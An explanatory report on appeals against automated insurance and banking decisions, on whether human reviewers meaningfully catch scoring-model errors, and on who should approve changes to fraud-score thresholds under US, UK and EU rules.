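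A claimant has at least 180 days to appeal a denial to the plan, which must assign a reviewer who did not make the first decision and does not work under the person who did. If the denial turned on a medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a suitable health professional. The claimant should send evidence from their own doctor at this stage, because a court that later hears the case will often consider only the claim file.

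Most private health plans must then offer external review, in which an independent reviewer reconsiders a medical denial and the plan has to accept the result. Patients normally have four months to request it. The reviewer has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases. For most patients, external review is more useful than learning how the software works, because the reviewer can decide that they need the treatment.

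Medicare Advantage patients have a separate appeals process and get less information at the start. They may get only two days' notice that their coverage is ending. UnitedHealth confirmed in a court filing that a nursing facility patient receives the detailed explanation only if she appeals. The plaintiffs allege that staff refused patients' requests for their nH Predict reports, saying the reports were proprietary.

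Homeowners and drivers can usually sue for bad faith under state law, but patients in employer plans generally can't. A homeowner or driver who sues can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, to seek the adjuster's notes, earlier versions of the estimate, any fraud score and the targets set for staff. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* reports that policyholders' lawyers advise asking for the AI's training data as well, because software designed to optimise payouts could support a bad-faith claim. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over such data, but the case against it was about a contractual promise. The argument for disclosure is stronger in a bad-faith case because the insurer's reasonableness is in dispute.

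Few people will sue over a $3,000 gap between two repair estimates. Many US property policies offer appraisal instead. Each side picks an appraiser, and an umpire settles any differences. Appraisal deals with the size of the loss, so it won't help if the insurer denies that the policy covers the damage.

### Laws that require a person to deny

Several states have passed laws to stop health insurers from leaving medical denials to software:

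| State law | Main requirement | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A physician or other qualified clinician decides medical necessity; software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground | January 2025 |
| Texas, SB 815 | An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | September 2025 |
| Maryland, HB 820 | An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care | October 2025 |
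| Nebraska, LB 77 | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial based on medical necessity | January 2026 |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director personally reviews each denial based on medical necessity | July 2026 |

The wording of the law matters when software recommends a denial and a doctor signs it. Nebraska's law seems to allow this if the doctor has some other basis for the decision. In Texas, the insurer would have to argue that the system played no part in making the denial. California's law requires the clinician to consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and a 1.2-second review is too short for that. These laws can require a person to decide, but how the insurer organises the review determines whether that person catches the software's mistakes.

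Federal law leaves many patients outside these protections. States can regulate the insurance that an employer buys, but ERISA generally prevents them from regulating plans in which the employer pays the claims itself. Around two-thirds of US workers with employer health cover are in such plans. Many don't know it, because an insurer such as Cigna may run the plan and send the letters.

State laws on denials are also unlikely to help Medicare Advantage patients. The judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California insurance laws because federal rules already govern how these plans make coverage decisions. Those rules require a physician or other suitable health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. Medicare's administrators added in 2024 guidance that a plan may use an algorithm to predict the length of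 a stay but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, UnitedHealth may have broken federal rules as well, but that question isn't part of the contract claims.

Congress could narrow the state laws further. In May, KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) noted that Congress was considering AI legislation.

### Fraud referrals in home and car insurance

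The state laws in the table apply to health insurance. In home and car insurance, automation is more likely to send a claim for investigation than to deny it, and the main harm to the policyholder may be delay.

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 after filing a claim for hail damage. *Huskey v. State Farm* alleges that the company's fraud-screening software subjected Black homeowners to more paperwork and longer waits than white homeowners. The lawsuit draws on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. State Farm disputes the allegations. In September 2023 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let her pursue a claim under the Fair Housing Act that State Farm's practices disproportionately affected Black customers.

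A survey can show that Black customers waited longer but not that a model caused the delay, because differences between local offices or types of damage might also explain it. To test the allegation, the plaintiffs would need the referral scores and the dates when State Farm handled each claim.

An insurer that monitors only denials could miss unequal treatment of honest claimants. Suppose it investigates 10% of honest claimants in one neighbourhood and 5% in another, and eventually pays them all. The denial rates for honest claimants are identical, but those in the first neighbourhood are twice as likely to wait for an investigator. The insurer should therefore also compare how long payment takes and how many documents it requests in each neighbourhood.

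The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023, covers all these types of insurance. Roughly half the states have issued it in some form. It states that existing laws on unfair claims handling and discrimination apply to decisions made with AI, and it calls on insurers to have a written programme for governing and testing their systems, including those bought from vendors. It doesn't ban automatic denials or give policyholders a new right to sue. Nor has it made testing universal. Recamara reports that nearly a third of health insurers in the NAIC's survey did not regularly test their models for bias.

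### European rules on claims

In the EU and the UK, the data protection rules on solely automated decisions normally cover a fully automatic refusal of a substantial claim, because the refusal affects the claimant's rights under a contract. The claimant then has the same rights to human intervention and to their data as a refused loan applicant.

Insurance law adds duties that apply whether or not the insurer uses AI. The FCA requires UK insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. Under UK policies taken out since May 2017, a customer can also claim damages if the insurer takes unreasonably long to pay. The insurer gets a reasonable time to investigate, but it would struggle to justify leaving a fraud referral unread for two months. A UK consumer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service about a breach of either rule.

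Under the EU's motor insurance directive, when someone is injured in a road accident, the other driver's insurer must send them a reasoned offer or a reasoned reply within three months. A reply that cited only an unexplained fraud score would not meet this requirement.

The European Commission's draft guidelines leave claims assessment outside the AI Act's high-risk category. An EIOPA opinion from August 2025 partly addressed this gap by calling for human oversight, record-keeping and explanations, in proportion to the risk, when insurers use AI that is not high-risk. The opinion guides national supervisors and gives claimants no new rights.

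### AI-made photographs and documents

Claimants can now use AI too, for example to generate a photograph of a suitcase they never owned and a matching receipt in under a minute. Some insurers and vendors of detection software have published steep percentage increases in doctored images, but these figures don't show how common the practice is without the number of claims checked.

Fabricated images, like card fraud, are rare, so a detector can flag more genuine claims than fake ones. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 claims that Alder receives contain a fabricated image, and its detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of genuine claims. It would flag 45 fakes and 199 genuine claims, so about 18% of its alarms would be right. Many phone cameras also use AI to sharpen or brighten ordinary pictures, which a detector might mistake for tampering.

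Alder should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask for more evidence. It can request the original image file or a second photograph, and ask the shop to confirm the receipt. Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed record of how an image was made, which can support a claim. Most genuine photographs have no such record, so a missing record does not show that a photograph is fake.

A claim can still succeed when some of its evidence is proven fake. Suppose the suitcase was real, but the customer had lost the receipt and generated a new one with the correct price. Many US property policies allow the insurer to reject the whole claim over a material lie. In the UK, the Supreme Court held in *Versloot Dredging* (2016) that a customer who lies to support a valid claim doesn't forfeit it if the lie makes no difference to what the insurer owes. If she had doubled the price on the receipt,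 she could lose the entire claim. A detector can't distinguish these two cases, so a UK insurer has to establish what she lost and what it was worth before it refuses to pay.

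## When human review changes the outcome

Sending a doubtful case to a person protects the customer only if that person can spot a mistake and correct it in time. Data protection regulators in the UK and the EU have begun to specify what reviewers need, and researchers have tested how well reviewers do the job.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, a decision is more than solely automated only if a person reviews it before the firm applies it to the customer, while the outcome can still change. The reviewer must have the authority to alter the decision, must be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and must take into account the data behind the decision. These conditions apply to every case, so if a bank manager checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are still solely automated. The firm should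 also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

The EU's data protection authorities apply a similar test. Their joint guidelines say a firm can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft by the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), quotes this rule and adds that reviewers should be free to consider facts the algorithm lacks. It also cites an Austrian court ruling that firms must train reviewers not to adopt results uncritically. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome.

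The UK and EU tests could still lead to different results. Suppose a reviewer studies every file properly and agrees with the score 97% of the time. She seems to meet the ICO's criteria, which concern what she does. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a court could treat that rate of agreement as a sign that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The lender would then need evidence that her review was real.

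It can be hard to prove that human review was meaningful. According to the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax service, the data protection authority was concerned that a person did not always meaningfully review the cases the service's systems selected, or that the service could not yet show that this happened. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that participants in an ICO discussion with employers and others also named proving that human involvement wasn't tokenistic as a key challenge.

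### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The drivers had complained to the French authority, the CNIL, whose notice *Automated decisions* (2026) describes temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent ones for low customer ratings. The notice reports a "complete absence of human intervention", so the case doesn't show what a reviewer must do.

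Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirms that the case concerns events between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed.

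The finding about temporary suspensions matters most for banks, because many of them freeze an account based on a score and let a person decide later whether to close it. The Dutch authority treated the suspension of Uber drivers as an automated decision because they lost their Uber income while it lasted. If the courts uphold that reasoning, a bank could hardly defend an automatic freeze on a customer's wages by pointing to a review the following week.

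### Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

The newest experiment tested people checking debt cases. When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, a US court can give the creditor a default judgment, but it should first check that the papers are in order. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026) trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real files. The students had up to ten minutes per file to check seven legal requirements. One group also saw an AI assistant's recommendations, each with quotations from the file.

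Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and needed 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted some that unaided students would have noticed. But the assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Combining the two raised accuracy over the assistant alone by only one to three points on six requirements and lowered it by two on the other, and the study did not establish that the combination was reliably better.

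In the main lending experiment, reviewers did little to correct a biased model. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, including 705 who worked in banking. Each banker chose between two loan applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier received a small sum in a game, seen it triple and decided how much to pay back. Some bankers chose alone, some had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "fair" model that used neither.

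Participants followed the generic model as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

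That conclusion is fair for the type of review the researchers tested, but bank staff can usually do more. The participants saw only the six characteristics that the generic model used, and could not open a bank statement or phone an applicant. A reviewer with no other information is unlikely to discover that a recorded income is wrong. Worledge's students could check each recommendation against a file that averaged 55 pages.

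People may not use evidence even when they have it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly even though they could see the image, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. Another experiment, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

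De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found more encouraging results in real decisions at a US child welfare hotline, where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look up records, so they had independent grounds for doubting the score.

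There is less evidence about fraud analysts, which is why *PixSim* had to assume how many frauds they stop.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

A reviewer who often overrides the system may be correcting its mistakes or adding new ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. It also describes a laboratory experiment in which people with algorithmic advice predicted better than those without it, but still worse than the algorithm. A bank should therefore measure results for each reviewer, because an average can hide the difference between good and bad reviewers.

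Suppose Alder's system proposes 1,000 account freezes and 20% of those customers are innocent. A wrongful freeze does €600 of harm, and each fraudster who keeps access costs €190. If a reviewer releases 100 accounts at random, about 20 belong to innocent customers, so the releases prevent €12,000 of harm but let through €15,200 of fraud. If 40 of the 100 accounts she releases belong to innocent customers, she prevents €24,000 of harm and lets through €11,400 of fraud. The break-even point is about 24 innocent customers, so she only has to choose slightly better than chance.

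Alder can check these overrides because fraud on a released account is usually discovered. To check overrides that turn an approval into a refusal, it should include some of those cases in its hold-out group.

Reviewers may also be more generous to some customers than to others. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, and Germans tended to prefer German applicants while Italians preferred Italians. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose model marks uncertain predictions for a person to examine. If the person refuses an applicant whom the model would have approved, a protected group can end up worse off than under the model alone. Overriding a refusal is most likely to help an under-represented applicant, because the lender may know something missing from the training data. A lender could reasonably ask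 for a second opinion only when an override leads to a refusal.

Human review can help every group and still create a gap between them. Suppose a system wrongly proposes to freeze 500 accounts in each of two groups, and reviewers release 60% of them in one group and 40% in the other. The review reduces the number of innocent customers who lose access from 500 in each group to 200 in the first and 300 in the second.

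### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its errors, which research suggests most people can't do reliably. If they can't, Green argues, requiring a human reviewer does little for the people affected but makes a flawed system look safe. The requirement helps an agency justify a tool it should not have adopted, and shifts the blame for the tool's errors onto frontline staff.

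Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve these justifications before the agency adopted the tool.

One answer is that people do sometimes catch errors, as the hotline staff did. This weakens the broad claim about human ability but supports Green's demand for evidence, since results vary so much between settings. Another answer is that accuracy isn't the only purpose of review. Reuben Binns (2020) argues that human judgement serves individual justice, because a person can consider whether a general pattern fits a particular case. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, likewise calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. A borrower may also value being able to explain her situation to someone, even if the answer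 stays the same, but all these benefits depend on the reviewer having time to listen.

Green wrote about governments, and a bank's fraud model wouldn't be put to a public vote, but the argument also applies to a bank that defends a poorly tested threshold by pointing to its reviewers. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own. For Alder, this would mean first measuring how many innocent customers the threshold would affect without a reviewer, and then how many of those cases the reviewers correct. If the first number is unacceptable and the second is unknown, hiring a reviewer doesn't justify the launch.

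### What a reviewer can check in 72 seconds

A reviewer who must clear 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. Other reviewers have had considerably longer:

| Type of review | Time per case | Cases in eight hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| A quota of 400 cases a day | 72 seconds | 400 |
| Los Angeles court attorneys checking default judgments | 4 minutes | 120 |
| Fraud analysts, as assumed in *PixSim* | 7 minutes | 69 |
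| Research assistants auditing the Los Angeles files | 14 minutes | 34 |

The court and audit figures come from Worledge and colleagues. Their results also imply that students spent about 49 seconds on each legal requirement when unaided and about 37 when assisted. At those rates, a reviewer with 72 seconds could check one requirement unaided, or almost two with a good assistant.

Card payments have shorter files. In 72 seconds, an analyst could read the details of the camera order, see that the device and delivery address were new, scan the last ten payments and write a one-line reason. She could not call the customer, contact the shop or read a letter from someone whose account Alder had frozen. If those steps could change the decision, 72 seconds is too short.

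Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that no single review time is right for every case, and that reviewers need enough time for the decision in front of them. A team with eight hours of review time could spend 45 seconds on each of 320 simple cases, which takes four hours, and three minutes on each of the other 80. But the team has to choose those 80 well. If it selects them by score alone, a customer with a low score and a serious problem gets only 45 seconds.

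Reviewing Alder's 1,200 monthly refusals would take 24 hours at 72 seconds each, or 200 hours at ten minutes each. The number of hours a manager allots therefore largely determines how thorough the reviews will be.

### Designing the review

The reviewer should see the facts before the score. An analyst who sees a red 0.34 beside the camera order may look for signs of fraud and overlook signs of innocence. Psychologists call this anchoring. The Dutch authority's draft cites an experiment by Green and Chen (2021) in which people were more likely to treat a case as a risk when the screen showed an algorithm's risk score. Hiding the score isn't quite enough, because the analyst still knows the algorithm selected the payments in her queue. The authority suggests adding some randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select, so she can't assume every file is suspicious.

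Explanations don't always help reviewers catch a model's mistakes. Gaudeul's participants saw how each characteristic had raised or lowered the applicant's grade, and still followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people rely more on its wrong answers, while explanations that people could check against evidence reduced that problem. "New delivery address: +0.12" shows Alder's analyst what the model did, but a link to the customer's last 40 orders, 12 of them sent to her mother at the "new" address, lets the analyst find the mistake.

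A stronger measure is to have the analyst record her own decision before she sees the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs of this kind, including one that asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, although people liked them least. The task was about food and nutrition, so how much they would help fraud analysts is uncertain. The extra step takes time, so Alder could require it for a random tenth of cases and check how often analysts change their decision after seeing the score, and whether their first or second decision is right more often.

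Targets can stop human review from changing outcomes. The clearest evidence comes from Poland's public employment service, where a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check any correction to an algorithm's result and that they would have to explain it. The Dutch authority reports that staff rarely went against the algorithm. In interviews with Gaudeul and colleagues, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system should not harm the career of a reviewer who has a throughput target. So a bank should not reward reviewers for agreeing with the score, or set a daily quota that they can meet only by agreeing quickly.

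The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, asks firms to log each override and the reason for it. This record is sensible, but it can discourage overrides if a tired reviewer can agree with one click but has to write a paragraph to disagree. Requiring a short reason for either decision makes the effort equal.

When a customer appeals, a different reviewer should decide the case. The ICO toolkit calls for a way to re-review decisions in case one reviewer has made a mistake, and US employer health plans must already use a different reviewer for appeals. The argument for this rests more on fairness than on experiments, but research on anchoring suggests that the second reviewer should read the customer's evidence before the first reviewer's notes. Otherwise, she may adopt the first reviewer's conclusion.

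### Testing reviewers with planted cases

A planted case is a file with a known answer that the firm mixes into a reviewer's normal work. The Dutch authority and the ICO both suggest using planted cases, which they call mystery shopping, but neither cites a trial showing that this improves decisions. In a related study of visual search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people looking for objects in images resembling baggage scans missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a customer's file is a different task, but a reviewer who almost never sees mistakes may well stop looking for them.

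Alder could take old cases with confirmed outcomes, remove the customers' identities and attach misleading scores. Some scores should wrongly favour freezing an innocent customer and others releasing a fraudster, because a reviewer who overrides every freeze would pass a test that contained only the first kind. Reviewers should know that the firm plants cases but not which ones, and the system must stop decisions on planted cases from affecting real accounts.

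The same method can test for unequal treatment. Worledge and colleagues ran 155 files through their assistant eight times each, changing only the debtor's name to suggest a different race or gender, and found almost no difference in accuracy. A bank could change only the customer's name in copies of a planted file and give the copies to different reviewers. Detecting a gap between release rates of 20% and 30% would take about 290 decisions per group, so the bank would have to pool results across the team.

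### Reading the override rate

Firms often report the share of the system's proposals that reviewers override, because it is easy to count. On its own it means very little. Write *e* for the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* for the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer overrides, and *g* for the share of correct proposals that she overrides by mistake. Then

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*g*.

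Two very different teams can produce the same figure:

| | Good model, careful reviewer | Poor model, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proposed freezes that are wrong | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong freezes the reviewer overrides | 90% | 9% |
| Correct freezes the reviewer overrides | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Decisions still wrong after review | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| Planted wrong freezes caught, out of 50 | about 45 | 4 or 5 |

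The planted cases in the last row distinguish the teams. If Alder plants four wrong freezes a day among 400 cases, it will have 50 results in under three weeks. A reviewer who catches 45 of them has a true catch rate of roughly 78% to 97%, which is narrow enough to rule out the inattentive reviewer in the table.

Alder can also use the results to estimate how often the model is wrong, by rearranging the formula:

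*e* = (override rate − *g*) / (*c* − *g*).

The estimate takes *c* from the planted wrong proposals and *g* from the planted correct ones, which gives 2% for the first team and 20% for the second. It assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, *c* will be too high and the model will look better than it is. The planted set should therefore include difficult cases, preferably copied from mistakes revealed by complaints.

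A rejection rate of zero is especially suspect. Worledge and colleagues took a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment in Los Angeles and found that the court had rejected none for failing the requirements they studied. Their own careful review found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, which the court's figures alone would not have revealed.

Override rates can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool and then gradually returned to their old habits. A bank that tests its reviewers only in the first month could miss a similar change.

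If a reviewer misses most of the planted cases, the firm still has to find out why. It can give her similar cases and allow five minutes for each instead of 72 seconds. If she now catches the errors, her workload was the problem, and retraining her would change nothing. If she still misses them, she may lack the necessary records or training. If she spots the errors but still approves the freezes, the firm should ask what she thinks would happen to her if she rejected them.

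## Who approves a change to the threshold

Changing a threshold needs tighter control than reviewing individual cases, but it is often unclear who is entitled to do it. A manager who lowers the threshold in Alder's euro business from 0.24 to 0.05 refuses another 5,100 honest payments a month, while a careful reviewer might spare a few dozen honest customers a month from refusal. At some firms, the manager can make that change with one edit to a configuration file.

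### How a threshold loses its owner

Four teams at Alder can influence how many customers it refuses, or hear about the results. The data scientists, who own the model, regard the 0.24 threshold as a business decision, while the fraud manager, who is responsible for the losses, regards it as a setting that came with the model. Operations runs the analysts' queue and wants it empty by evening. Customer service receives the complaints, but its records show only "card declined" and not the score.

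Suppose losses rise in October and the fraud manager lowers the threshold to 0.20. In November the data scientists retrain the model, and the new version scores most payments a little higher. In December two analysts leave, so operations has the system refuse the cases at the top of the queue. Each change is defensible, but each team knows about only one of them. By January customer service is getting twice as many calls about declined cards and can't trace the increase to anyone's decision.

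*Scoring and Modeling* (FDIC, 2024), a chapter of the US deposit insurer's March 2007 card-lending manual, describes a cut-off score as one way a bank puts its risk tolerance into practice. If that is right, the decision on where to set it belongs to someone with the authority to accept risk for the firm. According to the chapter, managers choosing a cut-off weigh extra revenue, extra bad accounts, and often marketing and customer service expenses, but the harm to a wrongly refused applicant is not among the listed factors.

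### Four possible owners

The business line usually approves changes to the threshold. Its managers see new attacks first, can react within hours and have to explain the losses. But their accounts include missed fraud and leave out most false declines, which can skew their decisions. A firm can partly correct this by charging the fraud team's budget for each estimated false decline. If the charge were €60, the fraud manager would have little reason to ask for a threshold of 0.05.

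Giving the risk team control of the threshold removes that conflict of interest, but the team would then be defending a number it is supposed to challenge. It also works less directly with fraud cases. After the first month of high fraud losses, when executives ask why the risk team let so much through, it may start lowering the threshold for the same reasons the fraud team would have.

A joint committee brings together everyone who holds part of the evidence, which helps when two teams disagree about what a false decline costs. But a committee that meets monthly can't respond in time to an attack that starts between meetings. Accountability is also weaker when eight people approve a change, since each can say the committee decided.

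A vendor can recommend a threshold, but somebody at Alder has to choose it. A company that scores payments for 200 banks sees attacks that no single bank would recognise, and a small lender without data scientists may have no better source of advice. However, a vendor doesn't know what a false decline costs Alder's customers. If a missed fraud costs Alder €190 and Alder accepts the 0.10 threshold that the vendor recommends to every client, it would be treating a false decline as if it cost €21, without ever having discussed that figure.

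The business line is still the best owner of the threshold, provided that one named manager answers for both missed fraud and false declines. If no such manager exists, the owner should be the lowest-ranking executive above both the fraud team and customer service. The second line then needs the power to stop a change, and the committee can limit itself to the few changes that are large, new or disputed.

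### The new US guidance

On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It replaces their main guidance on models, SR 11-7 from 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The 2011 text, in the copy published by the FDIC (2024), was more specific about roles. It made a "model owner" ultimately accountable for a model's use and performance, and gave control staff the authority to restrict that use. Those staff could let a business temporarily delay validation, but only under controls such as deadlines and limits on use. Banks were to ensure that only approved people could change a model's code, and to log every change.

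Under SR 26-2, a bank should define responsibilities clearly, but it decides how to divide them. The agencies kept the idea of effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who have the expertise, independence and standing to force a change. Reviewers often lack the standing. For example, an analyst in the risk team may be able to comment on a new threshold but not delay it.

SR 26-2 creates no enforceable standard, and the agencies state that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it. A footnote still allows action against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound" practices that result from poor management of model risk. In August the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the definition of unsafe or unsound practices. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an imprudent practice qualifies only if it has materially harmed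 the bank's financial condition, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners must meet a similar test before they can formally demand a correction, unless the bank has broken a banking law.

This leaves a gap when a threshold helps the bank but hurts its customers. The fraud team's €10 is what a false decline costs Alder, and the complaints team's figure adds €50 for harm to the customer. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would make Alder €25,000 a month better off and cause its customers €255,000 of harm. An examiner could hardly call that financially unsafe. The examiner could act if the refusals broke a law, as the CFPB found that Bank of America's fraud filter did, but falsely declining a card payment usually doesn't.

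### Is a threshold part of the model?

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes and software" whose "design or use" involves no such theories. Alder's fraud model clearly fits the definition, but whether its threshold does depends on how one reads the exclusion.

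A bank can reasonably argue that its threshold falls outside the guidance because a rule such as "refuse if the score is 0.24 or more" is deterministic. Stout's *Modernizing AML transaction monitoring model risk management* suggests that basic alert thresholds in anti-money-laundering systems may no longer count as models. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the narrower definition of a model was meant to reduce the number of systems covered. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new definition drops the old test, which treated a model as having inputs, processing and a component that reports the output. Under that test, a refusal could have counted as part of the reporting component.

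Stout's example, though, is about rules-based alerts, many of which work on raw amounts, such as a flag on every cash deposit above a fixed sum. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, regulators had already indicated in 2021 that such simple tools probably weren't models. A threshold on a score is different because it has no meaning without the model's estimate. If Alder derives 0.24 from the expected cost of each mistake, the rule's design also rests on an economic theory.

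The wording of the exclusion can be read in two ways. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) paraphrases it so that the words about theories apply only to software, which would leave every deterministic rule outside the guidance. Abrigo, which sells software to banks, applies those words to rules as well in *Model risk management*, and adds that the guidance covers decision engines.

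The better argument for including the threshold comes from the rest of the guidance, which covers how banks use models as well as how they build them. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies or misuses it. They also measure a model's exposure by how much its output matters to business decisions. Lowering the threshold on Alder's score from 0.24 to 0.05 would increase refusals in the euro business from 2,500 payments a month to 8,000, more than tripling the model's exposure without any change to the model itself.

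I find this reading more convincing for any threshold applied to a score. Under the alternative, oddly, the bank would carefully test whether a score of 0.24 means a 24% chance of fraud, then let anyone decide how to treat a customer with that score. Rules without a score need to be classified case by case. Refusing a card that its owner reported stolen involves no theory, but a rule against night-time payments above $500 from new devices might, if an analyst derived it from fraud statistics.

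Since the guidance isn't enforceable, a bank gains little from winning this argument. The agencies expect the bank's own risk management to set the controls for tools the guidance leaves out. The simple solution is to list each threshold beside its model in the bank's inventory, with an owner and the date it was last approved. Banks also have a legal reason to keep thresholds for money-laundering alerts under review. Mondaq's *Agencies review supervisory model risk management guidance and BSA/AML compliance* points out that the law itself requires these systems to be reasonably designed, and that a regulator could easily decide that an untested one isn't.

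SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI. If Alder replaced its analysts with an AI agent that read each doubtful case, the guidance would not cover the agent but would still cover the fraud model that supplied its cases. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" following an executive order. The framework covers credit decisions and fraud detection. It rates risk more by the consequences of failure and a system's freedom to act than by the system's technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions might be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

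Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework imposes no new requirements. In the law firm's summary, a bank may reassess a use after any material change, consider how reversible its decisions are and how they affect customers, and name an accountable executive and an owner for each use. Banks are free to apply the same approach to ordinary thresholds, and it would suit them very well because moving a threshold changes the consequences without changing the technology.

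### What the OCC used to advise on cut-offs

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded Bulletin 1997-24, the agency's most practical advice on who approves a threshold change, on the same day the agency adopted the new guidance. The bulletin was almost 29 years old.

*Credit Scoring Models*, a 1997 OCC bulletin, described moving the cut-off as the "easiest adjustment" when a scorecard's results got worse. A bank could raise or lower it to keep losses on target. It could also narrow its market, wait if the change looked temporary, or replace the scorecard, which might take 12 to 24 months. The OCC expected managers to handle cut-offs actively, but it didn't specify who should approve a new one.

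It was stricter about overrides. Banks were to set maximum override rates, decide who could override a score and in what circumstances, and track the results by reason. The OCC distinguished overrides that follow a bank policy, overrides that use information the score lacks, and overrides based on "gut feeling". It also defined two rates, for scorecards on which a higher score means a safer borrower:

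- The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank declines.
- The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom the bank approves.

The definitions matter because individual overrides can add up to a change in the threshold. If loan officers approve most applicants who fall just short, the real cut-off is lower than the official one. The FDIC states in its manual that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score.

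Some banks made their low-side rates, the share of applicants below the cut-off whom they approved, look low by leaving out the review band. For example, a lender might send applicants who score from 190 to 210 to an analyst, and approve 300 of the 500 in that band and 20 of the 1,000 below it. If it leaves out the band, its low-side rate is 2%. The OCC thought it inappropriate to exclude these applicants and recommended counting from the upper cut-off of 210, which gives 320 approvals among 1,500 applicants, or 21%. Many of the 300 approvals in the band may have been good decisions, but the bank has to review them to find out.

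The OCC also recommended a chronology log, a dated record of events that affect lending, and observed that many banks didn't keep one. With one, Alder's customer service team could have traced the January calls to the decisions in October, November and December. Banks can still use both the log and the definitions, though examiners can no longer cite the bulletin.

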